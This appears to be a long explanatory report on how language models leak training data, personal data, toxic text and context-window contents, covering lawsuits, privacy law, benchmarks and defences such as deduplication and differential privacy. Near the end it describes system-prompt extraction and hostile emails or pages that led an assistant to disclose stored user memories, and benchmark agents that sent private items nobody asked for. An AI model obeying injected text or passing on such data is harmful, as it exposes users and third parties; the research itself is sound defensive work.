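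A later experiment by Lemley and Cooper is consistent with that record. They tested Llama 3.1 70B on a novel that Meta had used for training, *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, the first named plaintiff. The model produced the hero's name and a plausible story about him, but it did not reproduce the book in thousands of attempts, although it can reproduce *Harry Potter*. The two rulings therefore give little indication of how a judge would treat a model that had memorized the plaintiff's book.

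The *New York Times* case is more likely to test this. In 2025 the judge refused to dismiss the publishers' claims about ChatGPT's output. In September 2026 both sides asked for a ruling without a trial. The US government then supported the fair use defense, telling the judge that training on copyrighted text should not expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. The parties were still waiting for a decision on November 2, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

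The publishers treat acquiring articles, training on them, retrieving them to answer a question and reproducing them in output as separate acts of copying. The judge could therefore rule that the training was fair use and still let the claims about output go to trial. The low rate of copying in ordinary conversations would help OpenAI on those claims because, according to Cooper and Grimmelmann, the share of common prompts that produce memorized text is likely to affect both the fair use decision and the size of any damages.

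### Personal data in the weights

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data but not anonymous information, so whether it applies to a model's weights depends on whether they count as anonymous. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, set out a test in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two things are very unlikely:

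- Someone extracts personal data about people in the training data directly from the model.
- Someone obtains such data by prompting the model, whether on purpose or by accident.

Both likelihoods have to be insignificant, given all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Regulators decide this case by case, considering cost, time and available technology. They expect the developer to document how well the model resists extraction.

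The test resembles Lemley and Cooper's, since both depend on how easily someone can get the material out, but it is stricter. Suppose a model gives a person's private phone number once in 1,000 attempts. A program could get the number at little cost in a few thousand attempts. A regulator could reasonably find that the model contains personal data, while a court that followed Lemley and Cooper might find that a model contains no copy of a book passage it produces equally rarely. If the model gave a ten-digit phone number only once in a trillion attempts, however, random guessing would work better, since it succeeds once in ten billion attempts.

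Extraction can be cheap. According to Rijo, a draft expert report for the Council of Europe cites a study in which extracting email signatures cost about $200. The draft was due for adoption in November 2026.

If the weights are not anonymous, people may be able to demand access to their data in the model, or demand that the data be corrected or erased. Unlawful training could also make later use of the model unlawful. Even if the weights are anonymous, the GDPR can apply to personal data that users type in or that the system looks up.

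Some regulators and scholars argue that a model's weights do not contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model stores only relationships between fragments of words. Stout (2026) makes a similar case in *LLMs Are Not Databases*, written for the International Center for Law & Economics. Stout argues that a model has no records to look up, and that verbatim copying is rare and mostly affects text duplicated many times in the training data. Stout concludes that privacy law should apply to a model's outputs, as American law generally does by penalizing disclosure, misuse and unauthorized access.

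A rule about output addresses the harm directly. But the absence of database records doesn't show that the weights are anonymous, since data can be stored in other forms, as a film is on a disc. A low average rate also doesn't protect people whose details are on hundreds of pages, and Stout accepts that those with a large online presence are most at risk. The Board's test handles this better because it requires developers to consider how easily someone could extract data about actual people.

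### False statements about people

Stout is right that an invented statement is not evidence of a leak, but such a statement can still break data protection law. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and a false statement about an identifiable person can be personal data.

The Austrian privacy group noyb has used this rule in complaints against OpenAI. The first, in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. The second, in March 2025, was for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man. ChatGPT had invented a story that he was convicted of murdering two of his children, but it also correctly gave the number of his children and his home town, and those details could be leaks.

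A person can complain that a statement is inaccurate without proving where it came from. For example, Fernando, the Spanish engineer whose phone number chatbots gave out as a pharmacy's, can show that the answer was wrong without knowing whether his number was in the training data.

Claims under other laws can be harder to win. GEMA also complained in Munich that ChatGPT had attributed altered lyrics to the songwriters. The court dismissed this claim because, as MME explains, the hallucinated changes did not seriously harm the writers' professional standing.

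### Trade secrets

In both the EU and the United States, information is a trade secret only if it is not generally known, has commercial value because of that, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect it. If a chatbot gave one company's source code to a competitor, the owner would have to prove all three and show that someone had acquired, used or disclosed the code improperly. An employee who had pasted the code into a personal chatbot account might have breached a duty of confidence, and the pasting would also make it harder for the company to show that it had protected the code.

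The competitor would usually be liable only if it knew, or should have known, that the code was someone else's secret. Discovering the same information independently is lawful, so a close match would not establish liability if the model could have written the code without the original. If the claim succeeds, a court can award damages and forbid further use, but it can't make widely known information secret again.

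## Offensive, sexual and dangerous text

People object to offensive text for its content, whether a model copied it or composed it. An insult that a model has just composed is as unwelcome as one it copied from a forum, and working instructions for a weapon are equally dangerous either way. By contrast, an invented phone number that belongs to nobody exposes no one, and a new sentence in a novelist's style usually infringes no copyright. Whether offensive or dangerous text was copied still matters to a developer, because deleting a document from the training data can stop a model from copying it but may not stop the model from writing something similar.

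### Two meanings of "leak"

Some researchers call any output of this kind a leak. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) count a response as a leak if a classifier labels it toxic, meaning that it promotes or enables harm rather than just discussing it. Their categories include hate, misinformation, sexual content, illegal activities and self-harm. Researchers who study extraction use the word more strictly. Nasr and colleagues use "training data leakage" to mean that someone can recover training examples the model has memorized.

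The wide sense suits a company that wants to know how often its product gives people harmful text. To measure this, Mendu and colleagues cut 10,376 snippets of web pages in two, at points chosen to make a toxic continuation likely. Six open-weight models without chat training continued the openings, and 26.7% of the continuations were toxic. The rate was 9.6% after safe openings and 76% after toxic ones, so the overall figure depends heavily on the share of toxic openings, which was roughly a fifth in this test.

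A count like this can't show where the text came from. One of the responses labelled toxic claims that microwave manufacturers have no interest in studying how their ovens affect food and health. The opening was already about the manufacturers' interest in telling a positive story, so a model could easily have written the next sentence without copying it.

The strict sense is more useful for deciding what to delete. It also matters when the original text is about a particular person. If a model reproduces a sexual confession that someone posted on a forum years ago, it may expose that person, which a newly written confession would not do.

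### Recitation and composition

A model can recite a stored passage. Nasr and colleagues recovered such passages from ChatGPT, including some explicit material. A model can also compose new text from patterns it learned from many sources. To compose an insult, it needs only the vocabulary and the usual form of an insult, which it can learn from different pages, and a prompt that makes an insult likely.

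Long recitations are fairly easy to recognise with the 50-token minimum and the matched comparison, but most insults are much shorter. When an insult matches many pages in the training data, a search can't show which of them caused the model to produce it.

Influence functions estimate how much each training example contributed to an output, which makes them a more direct way to look for the cause of toxic text. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) reports that the standard version failed to identify the training data behind toxic output. High-scoring documents often contained common words and punctuation unrelated to toxicity, and a single score for a long document could hide a short offensive passage in otherwise harmless text. Scoring individual tokens, with a correction for their influence on harmless output, worked better.

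### Harmless openings and toxic continuations

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) created the best-known test of offensive output, *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took about 100,000 sentences from web text, cut each in half and had five models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, write 25 continuations of each first half, up to 20 tokens long. They then used Perspective API, an automated scorer, to estimate the probability that each continuation was toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. They counted a continuation as toxic if it scored at least 50%.

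The models produced at least one toxic continuation in 82% to 90% of cases after toxic openings, and in 44% to 60% even after non-toxic ones.

These figures measure how often at least one of 25 continuations was toxic, so a single continuation would be toxic less often. GPT-2's rate after non-toxic openings was 48%. If every opening carried the same risk p per continuation, then 1 − (1 − p)²⁵ = 0.48, which makes p about 2.6%. The true average is higher, because some openings were riskier than others.

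The openings weren't typical of ordinary writing either, because the researchers took equal numbers of sentences from four bands of toxicity, which made half of the full sentences toxic. Going by their totals, more than a third of the 77,272 non-toxic openings must have been the first half of a toxic sentence.

Every continuation was shorter than the 50-token minimum, so the experiment can't distinguish recited text from composed text. Some results do suggest that the models were completing stock phrases. For 1,225 openings, all five models produced at least one highly toxic continuation. Those openings that looked harmless often contained an opening quotation mark or the start of a common expression, such as "full of". Such expressions appear in so many sources that deleting any one source would change little.

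The kind of training data still had a large effect. The same scorer rated 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training data as toxic. When the researchers trained GPT-2 further on non-toxic documents, its toxicity rate after non-toxic openings fell from 48% to 23%. Training it further on toxic documents instead raised the rate to 77%.

The scorer makes mistakes. It agreed with the researchers' own judgments on 80% of a sample of GPT-2's output, and tools of this kind tend to overestimate the toxicity of text that mentions minorities or is in African American English. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service ends on December 31, 2026, after which researchers won't be able to repeat the test with the same scorer.

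### Newer models

Researchers still use these openings. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) sets out a test of reasoning models with 1,200 of the toxic ones. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) applies the 2020 measures to two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters:

| Model | At least one toxic continuation after non-toxic openings | After toxic openings |
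|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, in the 2020 test | 48% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 without chat training | 20.3% | 98.8% |
| Llama 3.1 with chat training | 2.6% | 62.8% |

The newer test used a different selection of openings, so the fairest comparison is between the two versions of Llama. Chat training almost stopped toxic continuations of harmless openings but was much less effective when the opening was toxic.

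The form of the request also matters, because a model that refuses an obvious request can still write offensive text when prompted in another way. In *TriEval* (2026), four chat models, including Llama 3 8B, refused every openly abusive request, such as one for a message calling someone worthless. But *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) reports that the chat version of Llama 3 8B gave toxic responses to 38% of prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of benign and hateful text about minority groups. Three other small chat models did so for between 34% and 40% of prompts. The open-weight models in these two studies have at most 9 billion parameters, and the largest current models may behave differently.

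### Removing dangerous knowledge

Several groups have tested how far dangerous output depends on particular documents by training models with and without text on a dangerous subject or a harmless stand-in for one. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed documents that contained at least two keywords taken from papers related to biological threats. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a stand-in and removed individual medical tokens, leaving the rest of each document. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe an experiment at Anthropic that removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

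| Study | Text removed | Effect on the removed subject | Effect on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 8–9% of documents | Close to guessing when the model rated each possible answer separately | No apparent loss |
| Rathi and Radford | Medical tokens | Close to guessing on two medical exams | Slightly worse in biology, no loss elsewhere |
| Chen and colleagues | Weapons-related documents | Accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25% | No significant loss |

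Chen and colleagues describe their result as a 33% reduction because the filter lowered the model's score from 8.7 to 5.8 percentage points above random guessing. Even without the filter, the model had little knowledge of the subject, so the test could not have shown a large drop.

Knowledge of this kind depends on the removed text, but not on any one document. Rathi and Radford also tried removing whole documents. Their largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing power. When they removed tokens instead, it did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing power. A filter that works on whole documents misses medical facts in pages about other subjects, and models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2, for example, picked up some French from short quotations in English pages.

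O'Brien and colleagues found that the missing knowledge was hard to put back. Their filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of related text. But the models still did well on questions about the removed subject when the prompt contained a passage with the answer.

These were small models, and *DETER* (2026), a later experiment on medical knowledge, cautions that such results may not extend to larger models or truly hazardous knowledge. Commercial developers also filter their data but publish few details. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of an open-weight model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering out sexual material but does not report how this affected the model's output.

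### Removing offensive text

Filtering works less well against offensive language. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter models on C4, the filtered collection of web text, with varying amounts of added text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. On openings from the 2020 test, the model trained with 10% 4chan text scored 46 out of 100 for toxicity, and the model trained without any scored 31, only a third lower.

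C4 still contains some toxic text, so the toxicity that remains in a model trained on it doesn't prove that the model can compose insults from harmless text alone. Mendu and colleagues labelled 2.1% of C4's pages toxic, compared with 4.1% in unfiltered Common Crawl.

After further training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the order reversed. The model trained with 10% 4chan text now scored 13, and the one trained without it scored 30. Li and colleagues argue that a model trained on more toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, which makes the toxicity easier to suppress in later training.

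In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) similarly found that training only on the safest web text raised the rate at which models complied with harmful requests after fine-tuning on mathematics problems, from 38.8% to 43.8%. The rate fell to 33.6% when they added harmful text that another model had rewritten with explanations and context, and to 20% when they also added examples of refusals and moral lessons. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) likewise reports that rewriting toxic training text lowered a model's toxicity while largely preserving the text's meaning.

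O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because a precise scientific fact appears in only a small part of the training data, so a filter can remove it, while being rude or complying with a harmful request requires no precise knowledge. Rathi and Radford point out that the words in toxic text also appear in harmless contexts. This explanation is still a hypothesis, but it fits the results so far. A model's ability to compose an insult depends very little on any particular document, but it can recite a hateful speech only if it trained on that speech in some form.

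Deleting text can also remove useful information. For *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), annotators judged whether sentences should stay in training data. They marked 35 as invitations to substance abuse, including an advertisement for cannabis sweets that the filters had missed. But they wanted to keep 76 others for their practical information, such as health advice.

### A historian and a harasser

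Suppose a model gives two users the same two pages of a racist pamphlet from the 1930s, reproduced word for word. One user is a historian who wants to quote the text in an article about propaganda, and the other wants to send it to a neighbour to frighten her.

Whether the model recited the pamphlet depends on where the text came from, and here the model recited it for both users. If it had written a new pamphlet for the harasser instead, nothing would have leaked, but the neighbour would have been just as frightened.

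The content of a text determines whether there is any reason to restrict it, but not who should get it, because a historian may need the same words that would harm someone else. Such text is also difficult to classify. Mendu and colleagues' classifier wrongly labelled some harmless pages as toxic, and many of them reported hateful or violent incidents without endorsing them.

Whether the output is a leak depends on who receives it and for what purpose, unless a law or policy bans the text for everyone. If the developer allows quotation for research but not for harassment, only the copy given to a harasser is a leak. That rule is hard to enforce because a harasser can claim to be doing research.

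Filtering the training data affects both users in the same way. For example, Maini and colleagues had a model rewrite a web page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota as a conversation between a parent and a child. A model trained only on the rewritten version could explain the history but not quote the original page, as a historian may need it to do.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest storing scientific knowledge that has both good and dangerous uses in a separate database, not in the weights, and letting the model search it only for trusted users. The same arrangement could work for the pamphlet. The historian would get the exact text after proving who they are, and the harasser would have to find a copy elsewhere.

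## Leaks from the prompt, retrieved documents and memory

A company that keeps its customer records out of the training data can still leak them if its software copies them into the context window. The context window can hold the developer's instructions, retrieved documents, stored notes about the user, and results from tools such as a calendar or a payment system. A fault can also bring in someone else's data. For example, if the software uses the wrong account number and loads a stranger's invoice, the model copies from it as easily as from the right one.

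### How a model copies from its context

A model can repeat text from its context window without having memorized it, because models learn a way of copying that works on any text.

Copying depends on attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains how two kinds of head work together in a small model. Suppose the model has to predict the token that follows A B C A B.

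1. At each token, one kind of head adds information about the token just before it. The network's representation of C now includes the fact that C followed B.
2. At the second B, an induction head gives the most weight to earlier tokens that followed a B. Here that is C.
3. The induction head raises the probability of C, and the model outputs it.
4. At the new C, the same steps lead to A, which followed C the first time.

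The model can go on like this for a whole page. Larger models use more complicated versions of the mechanism, but they also find an earlier match and continue from it.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines induction heads by a test that rules out memorization. The model receives the same sequence of random tokens twice in a row. Nothing in the training data could help it predict the first half, but it can predict the second half by copying. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) reports 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters, in a test with 64 random tokens repeated once. A model that guessed would get each token right about once in 50,000 attempts.

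Models can also copy meaning without copying the words, so a confidential memo can leak as a paraphrase. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second set of attention heads that copy whole words or concepts instead of single tokens. With the token-copying heads disabled, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated exactly.

### Contextual integrity

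An assistant often needs private information to do its job, so keeping all of it out of the context window isn't practical. Privacy rules therefore have to cover where the information goes next. Under Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity, information should flow only in ways that fit the norms of the setting where it was shared.

*The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) defines an information flow by its sender, its recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the conditions for sharing it. Changing any one of these can make an acceptable flow unacceptable. For example, a customer's postal address belongs in a delivery order but usually not in a question to product support.

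A list of secrets can't express a rule like this. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) points out that the same item may be fine to share with a family group but wrong to share with a colleague. For the same reason, permission to read a file doesn't include permission to send its contents to someone else.

### Agents that pass on too much

Agents are models that carry out tasks with software tools, and they often draw on information from several settings at once. Goel and Gurevych tested 15 agents in 117 scenarios. Each scenario had a workspace of up to six apps, a task, a recipient, a list of items the output had to include, and a list of items it had to leave out. In their opening example, which involves no attacker, a user asks an agent to send the office supplies list to a colleague, and the agent also sends personal items from the same shopping list.

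On average, the agents leaked at least one prohibited item in 67.9% of scenarios. Doing the task well did not reliably prevent leaks. Claude Opus 4.7 included the required items in 81.2% of scenarios and leaked in 13.7%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro included them in 96.6% and leaked in 98.3%.

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test with newer models, using 936 tasks across 11 applications such as email, calendars and WhatsApp. In one task, a recruiter asks an agent to send the hiring manager an update on a candidate. The agent, which uses GPT-6 Astra, finds a background check among the files and includes it in the message. None of the instructions included a request for protected information, and every task could be completed without it.

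| Model and the software that runs it | Tasks completed | Tasks with a leak in one run | Tasks with a leak in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Kimi K3 in OpenClaw | 98.2% | 88.4% | 97.4% |
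| Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

The same model leaked more in some software than in other software, so a developer has to test the whole product, not only the model.

The last column also shows that much the same tasks leaked in each run. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked at least once in five runs on 46.0% of the tasks. If every task had an independent 32.5% chance of a leak in each run, that figure would be 1 − (1 − 0.325)⁵, or 86%.

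On average, agents leaked 17.1% of credit card details and 29.4% of US Social Security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. One explanation for the difference is that models are better at recognising familiar kinds of sensitive data than at judging whether a recipient should have an ordinary fact.

None of these rates describes everyday use. Guo and colleagues kept only tasks in which another agent had already leaked, and Goel and Gurevych searched for scenarios likely to cause leaks. The results are better for comparing agents than for predicting how often an office assistant will leak. The source of the leaked items is in little doubt, though, because the researchers invented the data and placed it in known files.

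### What assistants remember

Many assistants also carry information from one conversation to the next. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes the usual process. When a message arrives, the software searches its stored memories for related ones and puts them in the context window. The model then writes new memories, such as "Alice moved to Lyon" or a summary of the conversation, and the software stores them. In one run, a model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 messages. Because the model writes new memories partly from old ones, a single detail can end up in several memories.

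*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) audited five commercial assistants in June and July 2026. Two invented users had unusual values for 83 personal attributes, from home address to medical history. They mentioned these in ordinary conversations and never asked the assistants to remember anything. ChatGPT stored 67 of the 83 and Claude stored 26, with Gemini, Copilot and Replika in between.

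Users can't easily see how much an assistant has stored. Gemini and Copilot showed none of these attributes in their lists of saved memories. Across the five assistants, asking about specific attributes revealed 21 percentage points more of them than the lists did.

How the software stores a memory affects how easily someone can extract it. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues planted random codes in past conversations, then tried to extract them. When the memory held the original messages, they recovered 73% of the codes with Gemma 3 12B and 70% with GPT-4o-mini. When it held only a summary of key personal facts, they recovered 29% and 28%. Using summaries lowered the assistants' scores on questions about the user by only about five points.

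A summary of key facts often drops a meaningless code but keeps a diagnosis, so the improvement may be much smaller for the details people most want to protect.

### What deletion leaves behind

Deleting a message doesn't delete the memories a model has written from it. In the same experiments, when Chen and colleagues deleted only the original message, they still recovered about 20% of the codes from the summaries, the same as with no deletion. Deleting the summary, rewriting it without the code, or blanking out the code reduced recovery to zero.

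Commercial assistants also revealed stored information after Jarin and colleagues had deleted everything. Questions about specific attributes succeeded 26.7% of the time with ChatGPT, 23.8% with Copilot, 13.4% with Replika and 0.6% with Claude. They never succeeded with Gemini, though other prompts did 2.9% of the time. The account's owner already knows these details, but other people who use the account may not, and the owner had a right to expect the details to be gone.

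Some correct answers could be guesses. An assistant is unlikely to guess that someone has ulcerative colitis, but it could easily guess that they live with a partner.

Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, ruled out guessing by comparing each agent with a control. The first agent received a secret code and built its memory, and then the original message was deleted. The control went through the same steps with a neutral message instead. A single question recovered the code from the first agent in roughly two thirds of cases and never from the control, so the code must have come from the original message.

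The high rate is less surprising because the researchers had the software copy messages word for word into a summary and left the summary in place. In a harder second test, the complete code appeared nowhere, but its three parts were in separate records and the model had a rule for combining them. Three models reconstructed the code in 62% to 99% of cases.

Related messages can reveal a secret even if none of them states it. In the test conversations written for *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a contract might name a firm, a filing might name the firm's owner, and a dinner booking might name the owner's spouse. Someone who reads all three can connect the spouse to the contract. That would be an inference and not a leak, but it would still expose the connection that a person had asked the assistant to forget.

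Zhang and colleagues also found that an assistant's failure to answer doesn't prove it has forgotten. In one memory design, they deleted the message that stated the secret and ten others that a model had picked as related. The assistant's own search then led to the right answer for only 8% to 11% of the secrets. When they gave the same model all the remaining relevant messages, it got 41% to 46% right. A different question might have led the search to those messages.

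Deleted text can also survive in places the assistant doesn't normally read. *Forget the Lineage* mentions backups, index files and unused parts of a database. It also found that version 2.2.1 of mem0, a widely used memory program, copies the text of each deleted memory into a history table. The model can't leak this text unless software puts it back in the context window, but someone who steals the database could read it.

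### Hidden instructions and hostile text

A model can follow a developer's hidden instructions only if they are in its context window, where it can also copy them. Telling it to keep them secret makes copying less likely but not impossible. A user may be able to extract a password or an unannounced product name that the instructions contain.

Users often post what they say are a chatbot's hidden instructions, but the model may have made them up. Companies and users have published many such instructions, so a model can write a convincing new set and repeat it when asked again.

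The best check is a comparison with the real text. *Just Ask* (2026) compares instructions obtained from Grok 4.1 Fast with a version published by its developer, xAI. The two scored 0.89 for similarity of meaning, and the output included specific product details from the published version, so pure invention is unlikely. But a score for meaning doesn't show that the wording is right. Instructions for different chatbots also have a lot in common, so the score would be more informative alongside scores comparing the output with other companies' instructions. A model trained after instructions are published may also have memorized them.

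Hostile text makes context leaks more dangerous. A web page, email or shared file can contain text written to make an assistant disclose other information it holds. The model receives the user's request and the hostile text in the same context window, and it doesn't always distinguish between them. As a proof of concept, Jarin and colleagues tested whether Gemini would disclose stored memories in emails to an outsider. It revealed 59 of the 83 stored attributes at least once, including a home address and details of a miscarriage, although the conversations in which it did so had not supplied them.

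### Finding the source of an output

Suppose a user asks an assistant about a tax bill, and it displays an invoice with a stranger's name and bank details. A screenshot can show what appeared, but not whether the assistant copied a real invoice or invented one in the usual format. The company can investigate in four steps:

1. Check whether the record exists. If the name, account number and amount all match one real invoice, luck is practically impossible. If nothing matches, the assistant probably made the invoice up, although someone may have deleted the original.
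2. Read the retrieval log, which lists the text that the software put in the context window. If the invoice is there, the next thing to find out is why the software loaded it for this user.
3. Remove the document and ask again. Answers vary, so the company should ask several times with the document and several times without it. If the bank details appear in nine of ten answers with it and none of ten without it, the document is the cause.
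4. Change a detail. The document might only have prompted the model to recite a number it had memorized. If the company changes two digits of the account number in the document and the answers change to match, the model is copying from the document.

An outsider can sometimes do the first step but rarely the second. People therefore often ask the assistant where it got the information, but its answer is poor evidence. A model generates its explanation the same way as any other text, and it has no record of which weights or earlier tokens produced a previous answer. It may name a customer file only because that is a plausible source. If it points to a document in its context window, someone can at least check the document.

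A model's denial is no more reliable. When Jarin and colleagues asked ChatGPT in general terms what it remembered about the user, it mentioned 26 attributes, but specific questions brought out 59.

### CNN's complaint against Perplexity

CNN's lawsuit against Perplexity shows how these checks apply to copyrighted text. According to CNN's *Complaint* (2026), Perplexity's products retrieve pages related to a user's question from an index or the live web, then give the question and the pages to a language model, which writes the answer. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, has described the company's principle as "you're not supposed to say anything that you don't retrieve".

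Perplexity's browser assistant reproduced text from a paywalled CNN article by Stephen Collinson, according to PPC Land's *CNN sues Perplexity for copying 17,000 works in landmark AI copyright case* (2026). Screenshots show CNN's request to subscribe on one side of the screen and the copied text on the other. The article exists, so the assistant didn't invent the text. CNN published the article on February 9, 2026 and sued on May 28, which left very little time to train a model on it and deploy the model. The assistant therefore almost certainly copied the text from its context window.

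It is less clear how the article got there. The web page may have contained the full text behind the subscription notice, or the assistant may have used a copy in Perplexity's index or on another site. CNN alleges that Perplexity took articles from both CNN and third parties. Perplexity's retrieval log could show which copy the assistant used, and blocking the possible sources one at a time would confirm which one it was.

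The source of the text also determines what Perplexity would have to fix. Rijo explains that memorized text raises questions about the training data and the model, while retrieved text raises questions about the crawler, the index and the product. Removing an article from the index would stop the assistant from retrieving it there, but the model could still reproduce a memorized copy.

Other examples may not involve copying by a model. The complaint shows Perplexity's paid search service for developers returning long passages from CNN articles, but a search service can return text straight from its index without a language model generating it. PPC Land also reports that the free chatbot refused to give the full text of articles, while the paid services for developers did not appear to have the same restriction. If so, the services differ in Perplexity's rules for releasing text, not in what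 its systems hold.

Perplexity's spokesman responded to the suit by saying "You can't copyright facts", which defends summaries better than it defends passages copied word for word. The company has since asked the judge to dismiss much of the case, arguing that it isn't liable for automated answers to users' prompts, according to Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit*.

CNN also accuses Perplexity of inventing things. In one answer, Perplexity's chatbot attributed a garbled quotation about the football manager Mikel Arteta to CNN. In another, it told users they could get CNN's premium articles through a Perplexity subscription. The complaint calls this offer fabricated, but the companies had signed a preliminary agreement for such a service in October 2025. Perplexity announced the service publicly before they ended the agreement that November. The chatbot may have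 made up the offer or accurately repeated the old announcement. The retrieval log could show whether the announcement was in the chatbot's context window.

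## How developers prevent leaks

A model can't memorize a document if no version of it was in the training data, so the surest defense is to keep restricted text out. But developers can't recognize all of it among trillions of tokens, so they also limit what the model memorizes during training, alter the finished model, and check its answers for leaks.

### Removing duplicates

Models memorize repeated text more readily, so many developers delete extra copies before training. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) describes two ways Lee and colleagues did this with C4, a filtered collection of web text. One removes documents that are near-duplicates of others, and the other removes any string of 50 tokens that occurs more than once. Models trained on the reduced data generated only about a tenth as much memorized text and needed fewer training steps to reach the same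 or better accuracy, so this defense can save money.

Training datasets often contain a lot of duplicate text for developers to remove. *Merlin* (2026) gives exact duplication rates of 6.7% for C4, 18.6% for the news collection RealNews and 21.67% for the multilingual collection ROOTS.

The benefit of deduplication can be much smaller than tenfold. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) compares Pythia models trained on the Pile, a public text collection, with others trained on a deduplicated version. Those trained on the deduplicated version memorized only slightly less, possibly because they went through their smaller collection one and a half times and so saw some of the text twice.

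Near-copies are harder to remove than exact copies. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) planted sequences in a model's training data, then tested whether the model's training on them could be detected. With ten exact copies, the test reached an AUC of 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing. With ten versions that each had four tokens replaced at random, it still reached 0.87. Four or eight evenly spaced replacements are enough to get past a program that looks for repeated strings of 50 tokens. According to *Merlin*, a near-copy adds about 0.8 times as much to memorization as an exact copy. Ten slightly different versions of a press release, each on a different news site, would therefore add about as much as eight identical copies.

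### Removing restricted works and personal data

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how a team from Swiss universities cleaned the training data for the Apertus family of open models. The team removed pages whose owners had opted out of AI training through robots.txt, a file that lists the programs that may not collect a site's pages. Developers who respect these files usually check them only when they collect a page, but the Apertus team applied the January 2025 versions to pages collected as far back as 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the tokens in other languages.

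The team checked the million largest English sites and the million largest sites in other languages, and kept a site's pages if the site had no available file. The method also works by site, not by author, so blocking crawlers on a newspaper's own site doesn't remove an article that somebody has pasted into a forum.

To remove personal data, the team replaced each email address, IP address and international bank account number with a neutral label. A simple program can find these because they have a fixed format, but this kind of filter leaves in names, home addresses and remarks about somebody's illness, which don't. The team also left mathematical text and source code unmasked, because the program too often flagged ordinary strings there as personal data.

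*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google filtered "certain personal information or other sensitive data" out of the training data for its Gemma 2 models, but gives no figures for how much the filters removed or missed.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what a model can store from any one training example, so it works even if nobody has noticed that the example is sensitive. A training method is differentially private if adding or removing one example barely changes the probability of any result. For any set S of possible models:

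P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in S) + δ

Here D is the training data, D′ is the same data without one example, and M(D) is the model trained on D. Training involves chance, so the same data can produce different models. S is a set of models, such as all those that answer a certain question with a certain phone number. The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the closer the two probabilities must be. δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases that break the rule.

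Google's VaultGemma, an open-weight model with 1 billion parameters, was trained with differential privacy, with an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Each protected example is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Training on a sequence can make any outcome at most about 7.4 (e²) times as likely, plus an added probability of at most δ.

If a ten-digit phone number is in just one training sequence, a model that never trained on that sequence might produce the number by luck once in 10 billion attempts. VaultGemma's probability of producing it would then be at most 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ + 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is less than one in a billion. However many prompts an attacker uses, the guarantee limits the chance of success to at most about 7.4 times that of the same attack on a model that never trained on the sequence.

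### Clipping and noise

Developers usually get this guarantee by changing how training updates the weights:

1. For each sequence in a batch, compute the change to the weights that would most reduce the loss on that sequence.
2. If the change is larger than a fixed limit C, scale it down to C. This is called clipping.
3. Add up the clipped changes, then add random noise to the total for every weight.
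4. Divide the result by the number of sequences and update the weights.

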